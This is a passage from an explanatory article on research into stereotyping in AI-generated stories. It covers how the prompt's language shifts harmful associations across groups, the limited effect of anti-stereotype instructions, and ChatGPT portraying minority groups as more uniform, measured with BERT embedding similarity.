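The language of a prompt influences where the story takes place and who is in it. With Hindi prompts, 84 per cent of characters with a known origin came from South Asia. With English prompts, slightly more came from South or Central America (37 per cent) than from North America (33 per cent).

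Surprisingly, models gave Christian characters little education. Le Jeune and colleagues argue that "Christian" often led models to write about a working-class Latin American immigrant, so the harmful associations really concern class and origin. In the English stories, 78 per cent of Christian characters had a low income, 46 per cent came from South or Central America and 42 per cent did manual work. Models made fewer harmful associations with Christians in Arabic, Hindi and Chinese stories, where Christian characters were seldom immigrants. The explanation fits these figures well and is probably right, but the study doesn't test it, for example by specifying both religion and origin in the same prompt.

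The researchers predicted that models would produce more harmful associations about a minority in languages whose speakers live alongside it. They conclude that harmful associations adapt to the culture of the prompt's language and target such groups more, but the detailed results are mixed. Of the 26 comparisons with enough data, 7 showed the predicted increase, 4 showed a decrease and 15 showed no clear difference. The increases included associations about Latin Americans in English, Jewish people in French and people from the Middle East in Dutch.

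None of the eight comparisons for Muslims showed an increase. The only significant result was a decrease in Spanish, and it came from comparing Spanish with only Portuguese and Arabic. This study would be unlikely to find any remaining association between Muslims and violence, because violence isn't one of the traits it recorded.

Telling models not to rely on stereotypes helped a little. When Le Jeune and colleagues did this, the number of associations found in at least two models fell from 393 to 327. The number of harmful associations fell from 94 to 81, but this drop was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The harmful total stayed at 94 when the prompt asked for "fairness and objectivity" instead. Mentioning stereotypes in the prompt therefore seems to work better than asking for fairness in general, but most of the stereotypes remained with either prompt.

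### Portraying a group as all alike

A model can also stereotype a group by portraying its members as too similar, even if no single trait stands out. Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024) tested this in *The Effect of Group Status on the Variability of Group Representations*, using the version of ChatGPT available in July 2023. They asked it for texts of about 30 words on African, Asian, Hispanic and white American men and women, in 13 formats such as a biography or a funny story. They generated 500 texts for each combination of group and format, about 52,000 in all.

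The researchers used BERT to turn each text into a list of numbers, then compared pairs of texts by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The value is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, and texts with similar wording and meaning tend to have high values. The average similarity was 0.33 standard deviations higher for texts about African Americans than for texts about white Americans, 0.31 higher for Asian Americans and 0.18 higher for Hispanic Americans. The difference between women and men was only 0.04.

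These effects are modest. If the similarities follow a bell curve, a random pair of texts about African Americans would be more alike than a random pair about white Americans about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no difference. A reader would not notice this in one story, but over thousands of stories readers would encounter a narrower range of African American characters than of white ones.

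Lee and colleagues found the same ethnic differences with six other ways of calculating similarity, so the result doesn't depend on one embedding model. The cause is less certain, but they suggest that the training text may contain less writing about some groups, or more stereotyped writing. The labels could also contribute. Writers seldom specify that an American is white, so the word "white" may have had little effect on ChatGPT's stories, leaving them about Americans in general, while "African American" led to repeated mentions of heritage or community. That would still be stereotyping, because stories about some groups would focus on ethnicity while stories about others could be about anything.

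The finding extends beyond stories and beyond one chatbot's portrayal of ethnicity. Le Jeune and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson that compared language models with 3,200 human participants across 16 demographic identities. The models made groups look more uniform than they were, even where the models' answers matched a group's average answer.
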